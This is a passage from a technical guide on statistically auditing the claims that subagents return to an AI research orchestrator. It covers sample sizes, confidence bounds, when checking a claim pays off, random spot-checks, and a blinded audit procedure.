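| Margin of error | Trusted labels alone | Trusted labels with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 34 |
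| ±5 points | 246 | 134 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 371 |

An engineer may only want to show that errors are rare. If the error rate is e, the chance that 60 randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − e)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when e is 4.9%, so if 60 audits find no errors, the engineer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. When no errors are found, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits, so showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 audits. One error among the 60 outputs would raise the bound to 7.7%.

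Good subagents will often fail this test. If 2% of their outputs are wrong, all 60 audits will come out clean only 30% of the time. If any audit finds an error, the engineer should report the higher bound or plan a larger sample. Starting again and keeping only the clean attempt would make the 95% confidence meaningless.

The 60 outputs also have to be independent. Ten claims from one report may all depend on the same outdated directory. If the errors within a report have a correlation of 0.5, 60 claims from six reports are equivalent to only about 11 independent ones, by the same formula as for correlated votes. Finding no errors in 11 independent claims can only show that the error rate is below about 24%. Taking one claim from each of 60 reports avoids most of this loss.

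### Choosing what to check during a run

During a run, the orchestrator needs to prevent mistakes rather than measure how common they are. Without a check, the expected loss from an output is the probability that it is wrong times the loss that the error would cause. With a check, the orchestrator pays for the check and still suffers the loss from any error the check misses. The check therefore pays if

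probability of error × chance of catching it × loss > cost of the check

If 20% of claims are false, a check catches 70% of those, and an undetected error is ten times as bad as having to make a check, then the expected benefit of checking a claim is 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.4 times the burden of the check. This is more than 1, so the check is worth making. This assumes that the orchestrator can correct every error the check catches.

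Wrong rejections reduce the saving. True claims make up 80% of the total, and the same check rejects 5% of them. If redoing a wrongly rejected claim means a loss of 5, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.2, and the saving falls to 1.2. With a loss of 10, the saving would fall to 1, the break-even point.

The orchestrator should use the probability of error for the particular kind of claim it is checking. In the example, 14.3% of the claims used in the answer are false, so checking one saves 0.143 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.0 and only just breaks even. A false claim left out of the answer does no harm there, so checking it for errors saves nothing, though a check could still rescue a true claim that was wrongly dropped. When the budget doesn't cover every check, the orchestrator should choose those that save the most relative to the resources they use, as in Krishnamaneni and Kurni's ranking by vote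 margin.

Some checks should still be random, because the rule depends on an error rate that can change. Suppose the orchestrator believes that only 5% of claims from company filings are false. A check then saves 0.35, so the orchestrator never checks these claims. If a new model started misreading filings and the error rate rose to 30%, a check would save 2.1, but the orchestrator would have no way to find out. Checking a random 5% of 1,000 of these claims would take 50 checks and catch about 10 errors, compared with about 2 at the old rate.

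The orchestrator must record these random checks separately from the checks it made because a claim looked doubtful. Pooling the two without weighting would overstate the subagents' error rate. If every claim had a known chance of being checked, such as 100% for doubtful claims and 5% for the rest, the orchestrator can use all the results by weighting each one by the inverse of that chance.

### A full audit of a research orchestrator

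For the system that looks up company directors, an audit could go as follows:

1. The engineer writes down what counts as one claim and what makes it true. "Ms Lindqvist chairs the audit committee" might count as true if the company's latest filing on the day of the run says so.
2. Software logs every claim as soon as a subagent returns it, before the orchestrator reads it. The log includes claims from reports that the orchestrator later rejects or never opens.
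3. After the run, software marks which claims the orchestrator used. It then draws 100 used and 40 unused claims at random and saves each claim's chance of selection.
4. A model judge scores all the claims, without seeing which ones the orchestrator used.
5. An auditor checks the 140 selected claims against the original filings and records "true", "false" or "cannot tell".
6. Software joins the verdicts to the log and calculates the accuracy overall and for each group, with confidence intervals. It also calculates the PPI estimate if the judge's ρ² is high enough.
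7. The engineer uses the error rates to decide which claims the orchestrator should check in later runs.

The trusted labels should come from someone who can read the filings and had no part in the run. Two people can label difficult claims independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow a larger model, or one with tools, to replace the human. That costs less, but the audit then estimates how often that model would approve the claims, not how often they are true. People should therefore check a random sample of the model's verdicts. The planted claims described earlier can show how often the auditor is wrong.

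Auditors should not know whether the orchestrator used a claim. If they do, they may look harder for faults in the unused claims, which would make the orchestrator's choices seem better than they were. Software can prevent this by shuffling the 140 claims and putting them in the same format. It should remove the subagent's name, its stated confidence and the judge's score, and keep the record of use in a separate file until all the verdicts are final. The auditor must not see the orchestrator's final answer, because that would show which claims were used. Like the separate checker described earlier, the auditor should answer an open question before seeing the claim.

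Verdicts of "cannot tell" need a rule too, because dropping them would remove the hardest claims from the sample. The engineer can calculate the result twice, counting them first as false and then as true. If 5 of the 14 used claims that were not found true had been "cannot tell" verdicts, overall accuracy would be between 80.2% and 84.4%.

The result applies to the models, prompts and kinds of question in the audited runs. If any of these change, the engineer should draw a new sample. Between full audits, a few random checks in every run can give early warning that the error rate has changed.
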